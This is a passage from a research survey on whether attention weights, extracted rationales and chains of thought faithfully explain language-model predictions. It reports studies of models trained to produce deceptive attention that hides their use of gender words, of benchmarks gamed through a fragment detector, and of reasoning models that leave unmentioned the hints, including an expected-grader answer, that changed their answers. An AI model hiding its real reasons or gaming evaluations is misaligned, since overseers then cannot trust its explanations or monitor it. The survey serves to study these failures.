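The simpler model's high figures are partly due to the method. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed while taking gradients, so in a model that doesn't mix words, each word's gradient contains its attention weight as a factor. Leave-one-out scores don't contain this factor, but they also agreed better with attention in the simpler model, by about 0.375 on average. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither measure is a gold standard, and the previous section gave reasons to agree. Still, in the LSTMs the two measures agreed with each other more than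 either did with attention.

Next they changed only the weights. In one negative film review, much of the weight was on "waste". Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the model's output by only 0.006. For each text, they then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. For the same review, they found weights that emphasised "was" instead of "waste" and gave the same output. They measured the difference between two sets of weights with a divergence that can't exceed 0.69, and for many texts they found weights that came close to that limit.

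The main exception was positive cases of diabetes, where changing the weights did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these records are decisive, so a model that gives them too little weight misses the diagnosis.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding standard. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the inputs to the attention layer by importance, regardless of how those inputs relate to the original words. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed. The models sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible answers.

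Removing the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, which is mildly encouraging. In one type of model, whose last layer applies attention to whole sentences, removing the highest weight changed the decision and removing a random one did not in 8% to 12% of texts. But in 84% to 90% of texts neither removal changed the decision, even though there were usually ten or fewer sentences to weight.

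They then removed weights one after another until the decision changed. If attention ranks importance well, removing the highest weights first should change the decision quickly. They also tried ordering the positions by gradient. In every model with an encoder (a network that combines words before the attention layer), the gradient order changed the decision sooner on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. Without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. When the encoder was recurrent and attention covered individual words, they often had to remove a large fraction of a text's weights before the decision changed. When the encoder could combine only neighbouring words, decisions changed much sooner. Apparently a recurrent network spreads the evidence from a few words over many positions, so the decision doesn't depend on any single one.

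### Weights that a model could learn

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. In a trained model, one part computes the weights and the others learn to work with it. Jain and Wallace bypassed that part and chose new weights separately for each text, so no trained model had produced the alternatives. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, and the model combines their vectors into a single score, so we should expect many sets of weights to give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that people offer attention as *an* explanation, and the existence of another doesn't make it false.

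They first checked whether the models needed attention by giving every position the same weight. On the two news datasets, the F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms) fell only slightly, from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. Since the models barely need learned attention weights on these datasets, finding alternative weights there proves little. On the diabetes dataset, F1 fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

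Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained a complete model to copy the original's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible from the original's. One such adversary for IMDB had an F1 of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original, with an average divergence of 0.615 between their attention weights. They concede that such results should worry anyone who wants attention to give a single faithful explanation, but they also show that the text-by-text search had exaggerated how freely the weights can vary.

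Their last test gives some support to attention as an explanation. They trained a simple network that processes each word separately, using fixed attention weights from another model. On IMDB it scored 0.905 with the original LSTM's weights and 0.700 with the adversary's, compared with 0.888 when it learned its own weights and 0.863 with equal weights. So ordinary training produces weights that pick out informative words. But this doesn't show that the LSTM's predictions depended on those words in particular, because the adversary predicted just as well with weights that didn't help the simple network.

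They therefore think that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one wants from an explanation. If it only has to be plausible, a rival explanation doesn't count against it, and the way to evaluate it is to ask people. If it has to be faithful, they accept that a model can't be understood from its attention weights when very different weights could give the same prediction.

A developer could also exploit this freedom on purpose. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, chose a set of forbidden words for each task and added a penalty to the training loss:

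R = −λ log(1 − attention on forbidden words)

The penalty is zero if the forbidden words get no attention and grows without limit as their share of the attention approaches 1. One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. The researchers had skewed the data so that gender helped, and they treated words such as "she" and "Mr." as forbidden. In another task, they paired each film review with an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia and treated the review's words as forbidden.

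| Model and task | Attention on forbidden words, before → after | Accuracy (%), before → after | Accuracy (%) without those words |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, surgeon or physician | 50.3% → under 0.01% | 96.4 → 96.7 | 93.3 |
| LSTM, gender from pronouns | 96.8% → under 0.000001% | 100 → 100 | 63.3 |
| LSTM, review plus unrelated sentence | 77.7% → 0.07% | 76.9 → 61.0 | 49.1 |
| BERT, review plus unrelated sentence (highest of all heads) | 96.2% → under 0.001% | 90.8 → 90.2 | 50.4 |

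In three of the four rows, accuracy stayed well above what the model could reach without the forbidden words, so the model must still have been using them. The LSTM on film reviews, however, lost much of its accuracy.

The manipulated attention also misled people. Three graduate students looked at 50 biographies with the original model's attention highlighted and judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With the manipulated attention, they judged that gender had influenced none. They rated the manipulated highlights almost as trustworthy as the originals, at 2.67 out of 4 compared with 3.00. The sample was small, but the students agreed almost perfectly.

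Pruthi and colleagues found that the models got round the penalty in two ways. Recurrent networks copied the information to neighbouring positions before attention was applied. The LSTM still identified gender correctly more than 99% of the time when the researchers set its weights on pronouns to zero. A model with no recurrent network couldn't do this, so it made the forbidden words' vectors longer. In the three-word example, a weight of 0.01 on a word with value 48 contributes as much as 0.24 on a word with value 2. Premise 1 therefore needs correcting, because how much the model passes on from a word depends on the size of the word's vector as well as its weight. *Order in the Court*, a 2021 comparison of explanation methods, mentions a proposed repair that takes vector size into account.

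These models had been trained to produce misleading attention weights, which ordinary models may not do. But an auditor who sees only the attention weights cannot tell which kind of model produced them.

### Positions and words in transformers

The 2019 experiments mostly used networks with one attention layer. Transformers have many, and each one further mixes information from different positions. Suppose that after the first layer, the vector at the position of "film" is 30% "film", 50% "great" and 20% "Oscar". If a later layer gives that position a weight of 0.8, a heat map of that layer's weights would highlight "film", even though the layer takes in more of "great" (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40) than of "film" (0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24) from that position.

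Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, used gradients to estimate how much each input word contributes to each position in BERT. A position's own word typically accounted for 30.6% of the total contribution after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another word contributed most at 30% of positions. A linear transformation could still recover the original word at 93% of positions in the last layer, so a position usually identifies its word even though most of its content comes from other words. Premise 2 is also weaker in a transformer, because the residual stream carries information past the attention blocks.

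Brunner and colleagues proved that alternative weights must exist when a text is long enough. A BERT head averages vectors with only 64 dimensions, so for a text of more than 65 tokens, infinitely many sets of weights give exactly the same output. They propose subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. In BERT's middle layers, this removed a large peak of attention on the token that separates sentences, which a reader of the raw weights would have thought important. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) qualifies the proof much as Wiegreffe and Pinter qualified the earlier search. A model has to compute its weights from queries and keys, and short key vectors limit which alternative weights it can produce.

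### Attention patterns as clues

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews how researchers moved from looking at attention patterns to changing them. It argues that the patterns are still useful for forming hypotheses, but that only an intervention can show which heads drive the output.

Sometimes attention patterns don't even hint at why a model behaved as it did. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why models use a word after being told not to. The words "Do not" received 0.6% of the attention whether the model obeyed or failed, and the forbidden word in the instruction received 1.2% when the model obeyed and 1.1% when it failed. The paper calls attention weights "a *routing* signal, not a direct indicator of information use".

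When attention patterns suggest an explanation, researchers now often test it by ablation. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) sorted the heads in 180 small transformers by their attention patterns. Disabling attention in one kind of head made the models rely less on a hierarchical rule, while disabling it in another kind made them rely on the rule more. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) switched off heads that correlated with a property of interest and compared the damage with that from switching off the same number of random heads.

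Errors in ablation code can give misleading estimates of which heads matter. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found such an error in existing code meant to switch off single heads. An attention block's last step mixes the outputs of all its heads, and the code zeroed part of the result after that step, which removed part of every head's output. Huang compared this with a correct ablation on GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, using a task in which the model reads four words, then the first three again, and must supply the fourth. The two methods' estimates of each head's importance were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and their top five heads did not overlap.

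Using the correct method, Huang chose the top five heads on half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Switching off one of them cut the probability of the right word by about a third on average, compared with about 3% for a random head. None of 1,000 random sets of five had as large an effect. The model got 99.5% of these examples right with every head on, so counting correct answers could have missed much of the effect.

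Even so, it isn't clear that these heads are specialised for copying. Switching them off also hurt the model on arithmetic, and the difference between the two tasks was only slightly larger than expected from switching off random heads (p = 0.078). The evidence was even weaker in a larger rerun (p = 0.274).

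## Extracted rationales

A model can still use words with low attention weights, which is partly why those weights are poor explanations. Some models prevent this by discarding most of the text before making the prediction. The words they keep form an extracted rationale, a part of the input offered as enough to justify the prediction. A saliency map gives every word a score, whereas a rationale either includes or excludes each word.

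Researchers can also extract a rationale from an ordinary model after training. The easiest way is to keep the top-scoring words of a saliency map. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) instead searches directly for a good selection. Both methods explain a prediction that the model made from the whole text. In the stricter select-then-predict design, one network selects words and a second network predicts from those words alone.

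### Learning what to select

In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained two networks together. The generator selects words from a text, and the encoder, which later papers usually call the predictor, predicts the text's rating from those words. They trained both networks on texts and ratings, without any examples of good rationales.

For each word t, the generator sets m_t to 1 to keep the word or 0 to drop it. Training minimises the cost

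cost = ‖enc(m, x) − y‖² + λ₁ Σ m_t + λ₂ Σ |m_t − m_{t−1}|

where y is the correct rating and enc(m, x) is the encoder's prediction from the selected words. The first term is the prediction error. The second counts the selected words, and the third counts the places where the selection starts or stops, which favours phrases over scattered words. In "An Oscar film, not great", selecting "Oscar film" adds 2λ₁ + 2λ₂ to the cost. Selecting "Oscar" and "not" adds 2λ₁ + 4λ₂, because the selection starts and stops twice.

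An ordinary gradient can't pass through a yes-or-no choice, and a text of 100 words has about 10³⁰ possible selections, far too many to try. So the generator outputs probabilities, and the training program draws a few selections at random according to them. It then estimates the gradient for the generator's parameters θ as

average of cost(m) × ∂ log p(m | x) / ∂θ

over the samples, where p(m | x) is the probability of drawing that selection. Moving θ against this gradient shifts probability from costly selections to cheap ones. The encoder learns from the same samples in the usual way. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, later replaced the sampling step with a form of selection that gradients can pass through.

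Lei and colleagues tested their design on beer reviews whose writers had rated appearance, smell and palate separately. These ratings tend to rise and fall together, so the researchers picked reviews whose ratings diverged more. For about 1,000 test reviews, annotations showed which aspect each sentence described. The table gives the percentage of selected words that came from a sentence about the right aspect.

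| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler model using words and word pairs | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Highest attention weights | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Generator, each word chosen separately | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| Generator, each choice depends on earlier ones | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

All the methods selected 13% or 14% of the words for appearance and 7% for the other two aspects. In a separate test that predicted all the ratings at once, the encoder did almost as well from a few words as from the full review. On a forum for Ubuntu users, selecting about a third of each question's text slightly improved the search for similar questions, raising a measure of ranking quality from 53.0 to 55.6.

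The precision figures are less impressive than they look. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) points out that a generator can find the right sentence from its topic alone. It could score well on smell by selecting words about smell, even if they don't reveal the reviewer's opinion of the smell.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

To make such methods comparable, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label. The texts range from film reviews to reports of clinical trials. Overlap with the human markings measures how plausible a rationale is. For faithfulness, they proposed two other measures:

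sufficiency = P(x) − P(r)

comprehensiveness = P(x) − P(x without r)

Here P is the probability of the label that the model predicts for the full text x, and r is the rationale. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the probability a lot. Confusingly, it also has *low* sufficiency, because the rationale alone gives nearly the same probability as the full text. The comprehensiveness of a single word is its leave-one-out score.

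The toy classifier gives "An Oscar film, not great" a score of 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 and a probability of 0.88, so it labels this negative review as positive.

| Rationale | P from rationale alone | Sufficiency | P from the rest | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.88 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Oscar | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Oscar, great | 0.95 | −0.07 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

"Great" and "Oscar" are each enough for the positive label, so there is no single correct rationale, although both measures rank "great" higher. The model also uses "Oscar" and "not", but "great" gets a perfect sufficiency of 0 because "Oscar" adds 1 to the score and "not" subtracts 1.

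Real texts can be just as redundant. *What made you do this?* (2018) shows a beer review with three non-overlapping sets of words, each enough on its own for the model to make a positive prediction about aroma. Someone who saw only one set could wrongly assume that the prediction depended on it.

The pair "Oscar, great" does best on both measures, partly because it is longer, so a fair comparison has to control for length. *Tree-of-Evidence* (2026) compares methods under fixed limits on the amount of evidence, and reports that its own selections preserve the model's behaviour better than those of LIME, SHAP and gradient maps at a given length.

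DeYoung and colleagues used their measures to compare saliency methods, averaging results over selections from the top 1% to the top 50% of words. On a fact-checking dataset, attention weights had a comprehensiveness of 0.037, hardly better than random scores (0.034), while LIME reached 0.212. On film reviews, attention agreed better than LIME with the evidence people had marked (0.417 against 0.280) but had lower comprehensiveness (0.129 against 0.187), so judging by human agreement would have favoured the less faithful method.

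A developer can also game both measures, because computing them involves running the model on fragments that look different from ordinary text. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds a detector that recognises these fragments, so the model can respond to them differently while treating full texts as before. On the clinical-trial dataset, this raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen rationales from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's F1 score on the task stayed at 58.2.

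### When the choice of words carries the answer

DeYoung and colleagues didn't apply these two measures to select-then-predict models, which they regard as "inherently faithful" because we know exactly which words the predictor used. That is true of the predictor, but the generator processes the whole text, and its choice of words can encode its own prediction.

Yu and colleagues give a simple example of such a code. The generator selects the last word of every positive text and the first word of every negative one. It blanks out the other words instead of deleting them, so the predictor can tell where the selected word was. If the generator contained our toy classifier, its rationale for "An Oscar film, not great" would be "great", which happens to look sensible. For "Great fun on a Sunday" it would be "Sunday". The predictor would reproduce the toy classifier's label every time, but the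 rationales wouldn't show why the generator had chosen that label.

Training can favour codes like this, because the length penalty meant to keep rationales readable also rewards the shortest possible code. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that if the text fully determines the label, and there are at least as many words as labels, the best solution under such a penalty selects at most one word.

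Yu and colleagues tested whether the generator in Lei and colleagues' design signals the label through the words it selects. They trained the design to judge the appearance of beers. It tended to select colour words such as "dark-brown" and "yellow", and was 76.4% accurate, compared with 82.3% for a model that used the full text. Yu and colleagues concluded that the generator was using some colours to signal a positive label and others a negative one. The results suggest this, but colour is part of a beer's appearance, so some of these words may have been real evidence for the label.

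Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, tested for codes more directly by training a classifier on the positions of the selected words, without the words themselves. With Lei and colleagues' design, the classifier was right 69.1% of the time on IMDB reviews, where chance is 50%, and 41.4% on news topics, where chance is 25%. With FRESH, a design that trains the two networks separately, it was right 54.2% and 35.4% of the time. The positions carry information about the answer, and still carry some when the networks train separately. As Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, this shows only that nothing in the design prevents the predictor from using the information, not that it does so.

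A rationale can also mislead when the selected words are real evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a model that reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short" and labels it negative. The generator has learned to associate "Iran" with bad reviews, but it has also learned from human rationales, and people seldom give a country's name as their reason. So it selects "disappointed", and the predictor also outputs a negative label. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would make the label positive, but a reader couldn't guess that from the rationale. This seems to me more worrying than a code, since a rationale of "Sunday" at least looks wrong.

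Jacovi and Goldberg reverse the order. The model first predicts from the full text, then a selector looks for words that support the prediction, and a final step checks that the model gives the same label on those words alone. This guarantees only that the words are *sufficient* for the label, so other words may also have influenced the prediction. On the toy classifier, "great" and "Oscar" would both pass the check. They therefore also require the selected words to explain why the model chose one label over a particular alternative.

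### Training against codes

When the generator uses its word choices as a code for the label, most of the real evidence stays among the unselected words. Yu and colleagues therefore add a third network that tries to predict the label from those words, and they penalise the generator when this network succeeds. They also try a generator that first predicts the label and then selects words to match it.

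| Design, selecting 10% of a beer review | Accuracy (%) | Selected words matching human annotations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Generator predicts the label first | 87.1 | 68.4 |
| Generator predicts the label first, plus third network | 86.2 | 85.7 |

Accuracy with the full text was 87.6%. When the generator predicted the label before selecting text, accuracy came close to this level, but the selections became much worse, as one would expect if they were encoding the predicted label. Adding the third network restored most of the selections' quality and lowered accuracy only slightly.

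*Have We Learned to Explain?* proposes evaluating selections with a separate predictor that can handle any subset of the input. This predictor is not trained alongside the generator, so it cannot learn the generator's code.

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, argued that the problem can arise even when the data contain no misleading patterns. For example, full stops are equally common in positive and negative reviews. But if an untrained generator happens to select them more often from positive ones, the predictor learns to associate full stops with positive reviews, which rewards the generator for selecting more of them. In one of their examples, which they admit they picked for effect, the entire rationale for a positive beer review is a single full stop.

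To show how easily this happens, they trained a predictor on an arbitrary 10% of each review. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training data, but a predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments. The fragments evidently contained little sentiment. The first predictor also did poorly on new reviews, so it may have memorised many of the fragments.

Their solution is an attacker, a network that selects words from a review to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as positive, the attacker will select one from a negative review. The predictor then learns to give each label equal probability on whatever the attacker selects. The attacker might select genuine criticism from a mixed but positive review, which could teach the predictor to ignore criticism. However, Liu and colleagues prove that under a mild assumption the predictor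 still assigns such words to the right label with a probability of at least 0.75.

Adding the attacker to the design of Lei and colleagues improved overlap with human rationales in all nine beer-review settings, by 0.9 to 9.0 points of F1. However, this overlap measures plausibility, so it can't rule out the "Iran" problem. The absolute scores are also modest. For appearance, with about 10% of the text selected, the best F1 was 33.6 with BERT and 57.8 with smaller recurrent networks.

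Other recent work changes what the generator learns from. The usual objective rewards selections that reveal the most about the label, which a code for the label does perfectly. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) replaces this objective with a measure based on the size of the activations in the network's last layer. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) notes that the generator can't learn what to select until the predictor is competent, and the predictor can't become competent without good selections. It therefore has small models learn from a larger model's rationales, which significantly improves their predictions. The paper repeats the claim that this design guarantees faithfulness, but the larger model's rationales can't ensure that if they also hide its reasons.

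### Does selecting words protect against distraction?

A model that discards most of its input might be harder to mislead with irrelevant text. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) tested this by adding sentences such as "The tea looks horrible" to the beginning or end of a text, without changing the correct answer. It compared an ordinary BERT model with two rationale models, VIB, which learns by sampling selections, and SPECTRA, which computes its selection without randomness. The table shows scores before and after the attack (F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for the rest).

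| Dataset | Full text | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC (questions about a passage) | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer appearance | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

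The attack lowered the rationale models' scores less than the full-text model's on four of the five datasets, and the difference was very large on beer reviews. But the rationale models often started from a lower score. On SQuAD, both rationale models still scored below the full-text model after the attack, so a developer who cared about the final result would choose it there.

On hotel reviews, selecting a rationale made the model more vulnerable to added text. When Chen and colleagues added a sentence calling a car "dirty" or "clean", VIB selected the adjective 98.5% of the time, compared with half the time for "old" or "new". The generator had learned which words tend to matter for cleanliness but not whether they described the hotel, and once it selected "dirty", the predictor had little other text to use. The position of the added sentence also mattered. On SQuAD, VIB's score fell from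 77.1 to 40.9 when the sentence came first, but only to 72.1 when it came last.

Training on human rationales made VIB more vulnerable. On MultiRC, it raised the agreement between VIB's selections and the human ones from 15.8 to 36.1, but VIB also selected the added sentence more often, 58.7% of the time instead of 35.8%. Inserting random Wikipedia sentences during training and teaching the generator to leave them out raised VIB's accuracy under attack on FEVER from 82.6% to 87.0%, even though the random sentences did not resemble the attacks.

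An attack can also change the rationale without changing the prediction, so accuracy tests would miss it. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) found existing models very vulnerable to such attacks. Training them to keep their predictions stable under attack did not make their rationales significantly more stable.

### Evidence quoted by large language models

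A large language model can produce an extracted rationale without a special design, by quoting the passages that support its answer. However, the answer may also depend on the rest of the text. *SAE-Audit* (2026) asked two models to predict from 250 clinical-trial protocols whether each trial would be completed, and to quote up to five pieces of evidence. One model, deepseek-v4-flash, gave exactly the same probability for 37% of the protocols after the researchers deleted the evidence it had cited.

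Some of these quotations may still have been faithful, since other passages could have supported the same answer, as with "great" and "Oscar". Rounding in a model's answers could also hide a small change. The result also depended on the task. When the models predicted how many patients a trial would enrol, the cited passages mattered nearly twice as much as random ones.

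## Written rationales and chains of thought

A language model can also explain an answer in its own words. Such a written rationale is easier to read than a heat map and can give reasons that are not in the input. How much it can reveal depends first on when the model writes it.

A language model never changes a token it has already written, so an explanation that follows an answer can't have influenced that answer. When the model writes out its reasoning first, which researchers call a chain of thought, the reasoning becomes part of the input for the answer. It can therefore influence the answer, though it may have no effect.

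Suppose we split the toy classifier into two steps. The first reads the review and writes the value of h in a note, and the second computes the score from the words and the note. On "not bad", the first step writes "h = 1" and the score is 1. If we change the note to "h = 0", the score falls to −3 and the label becomes negative, so the classifier is using the note. Now suppose the second step doesn't use the note and works out h again from the words. This version writes the same notes and gives the same labels, so we could tell the two versions apart only by changing a note.

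### Explanations written after the answer

Researchers first taught models to write explanations by training them on human ones. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu and colleagues (2018) added human explanations to a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs. For each pair, a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one model to choose a label and then explain it. Another wrote the explanation first and chose the label from the explanation alone, so the explanation certainly affected the label. As with extracted rationales, though, this doesn't show why the model wrote that explanation and not another.

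Two years later, in *Make Up Your Mind!* (2020), Camburu and colleagues searched for inputs that make such a model contradict itself. They produced statements that contradict an explanation the model had given. A second network, trained to infer an input from an explanation, then suggested inputs that might lead the model to write those statements.

An explainer of the toy classifier could contradict itself by saying that "not bad" is positive because "not" reverses the word after it, and that "not great" is positive because "not" doesn't affect the word after it. Each explanation fits its own label, but they can't both describe the same model. The contradiction doesn't reveal which one is false, and both could be. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many failures of current models are contradictions like this, which appear only when someone compares the answers to related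 inputs.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added two numbers with the mechanism it had used. They asked the model for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it described adding the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carrying the 1, and adding the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9), as children learn to do at school.

The researchers' attribution graph, which links the internal features that lead to an output, shows a different method with two parallel routes. One route estimates the size of the answer by combining features for numbers of roughly the right size into a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other route finds the last digit, using a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which leads to a feature for "the sum ends in 5". Together, the routes give 95, the number ending in 5 that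 is closest to 92.

The last-digit feature was also active in text that was not explicitly about arithmetic. In one example, the model had to supply the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected if the feature determines the last digit of the sum.

The model's explanation is right that 6 and 9 determine the last digit, but the graph contains no carrying step. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text and learned to add through a separate process. If so, a model could give the textbook explanation of almost any skill, whatever it does internally.

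### Cutting short and corrupting the chain

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered chains of thought to test whether models use them. They ran a model with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tasks and collected 100 chains for each question. The chains averaged four sentences.

One test cut the chain of thought off after each sentence and asked the model for its answer straight away. Another put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue. One problem, for example, required taking 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. When the 24% was changed to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, and picked 4.67%, which was wrong.

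For each test, they plotted how often the model kept its original answer against how much of the original chain remained, and used the area above the curve as a score. A score of 0 means that tampering never changed the answer.

| Task | Accuracy without chain (%) | Accuracy with chain (%) | Score, chain cut short | Score, mistake added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
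| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three school science tasks. A chain can also influence answers without making them much more accurate. The model relied on the chain more on LogiQA and HellaSwag than on ARC Easy, even though the chain barely improved accuracy on LogiQA and reduced it on HellaSwag.

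Lanham and colleagues also tested for two hidden uses of the chain. To check whether a model benefits from the extra computation that a longer text allows, whatever the text contains, they replaced the chains with rows of dots. This gave no gain in accuracy over having no chain. To check whether a model stores information in its choice of words, unnoticed by readers, they had another model rephrase the chains. Accuracy stayed almost the same.

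On seven of the eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a chain more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. The larger model could probably answer more of the questions without a chain. Lanham and colleagues note that they could not independently observe the model's real reasoning, so each test can rule out only one way for a chain to be unfaithful. A chain may also be faithful even when the answer doesn't depend on it, because the model may have gone through the same steps internally.

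Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied how this reliance depends on task difficulty. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, changed one step of its chain, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. The model could silently ignore the error, correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. In the table, the first number is the model's ordinary accuracy and the second is how often it gave a wrong answer after the change.

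| Dataset | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.5% / 3.9% | 55.3% / 12.4% | 38.5% / 5.1% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.8% / 22.3% | 40.8% / 62.8% | 52.4% / 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) | 57.9% / 40.9% | 40.1% / 65.5% | 20.2% / 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama followed the error more often on tasks they found harder. The DeepSeek model, which had learned from a reasoning model, rarely followed it.

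The datasets also differ in the kind of error. Jia and Mu originally changed numbers in GSM8K and statements in the other two, so they ran the missing combinations on Gemma. False statements misled it on only 6.5% of GSM8K chains, while changed numbers misled it on 64.5% of chains for a harder arithmetic task. Across 29 MMLU subjects, all with the same format and kinds of error, the rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

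A wrong answer doesn't always mean that the model followed the planted error. A model that only just got a hard question right might get it wrong after any disturbance. Human annotators also found scoring mistakes. In a random sample from BIG-Bench Hard, they counted 24% of cases as following the error, compared with 44% by the paper's own labels. Their figures for MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (0%) were lower still, so the trend remains, but it is weaker than in the paper's table.

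The trend complicates supervising a model by reading its chains. On easy tasks, a mistake in the chain may have no effect on the answer, so a monitor would raise false alarms. On hard tasks, the mistake affects the answer, and the monitor has to catch it before the model acts on it. Jia and Mu stress that they measured only whether the chain determines the answer, not whether it describes the model's internal computation.

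### Planting a hint

A chain that affects the answer can still omit the strongest influence on it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts with a feature that pointed to a particular answer, such as worked examples whose correct option was always in the same position. The models chose that answer more often, but they gave other reasons in their chains and didn't mention the feature.

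Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains before answering, do better on such tests. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that they mention these cues significantly more often than other models do. But they still omit many of them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of them and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. Rewarding the models for correct answers improved these rates only a little before the gains levelled off.

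*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to that answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with model size.

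These numbers depend heavily on how one decides whether a chain acknowledges a hint. Young also used a second method, which counted any chain containing certain phrases as acknowledging the hint and sent the rest to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, Claude as judge (%) | Acknowledged, phrases and panel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
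| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Hidden data about the question contain this answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The professor's hint ranked second from bottom when Claude judged the chains and top under the phrase test. Claude had to decide whether the chain depended on the hint, but a chain could pass the phrase test by mentioning the professor and then giving other reasons. The wording of the hints probably matters too. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints in 74.8% of cases in Young's test, almost twice the rate that Yanda Chen and colleagues found, and Young's hints were more explicit. A score such as "39% faithful" therefore means little without the details of the test.

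People who use a reasoning model often read only its final answer. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to the hint. In 55.4% of cases the words appeared only in the reasoning, in 32.4% they appeared in both, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. GPT-OSS-120B used them in its reasoning 93% of the time but never in its answers.

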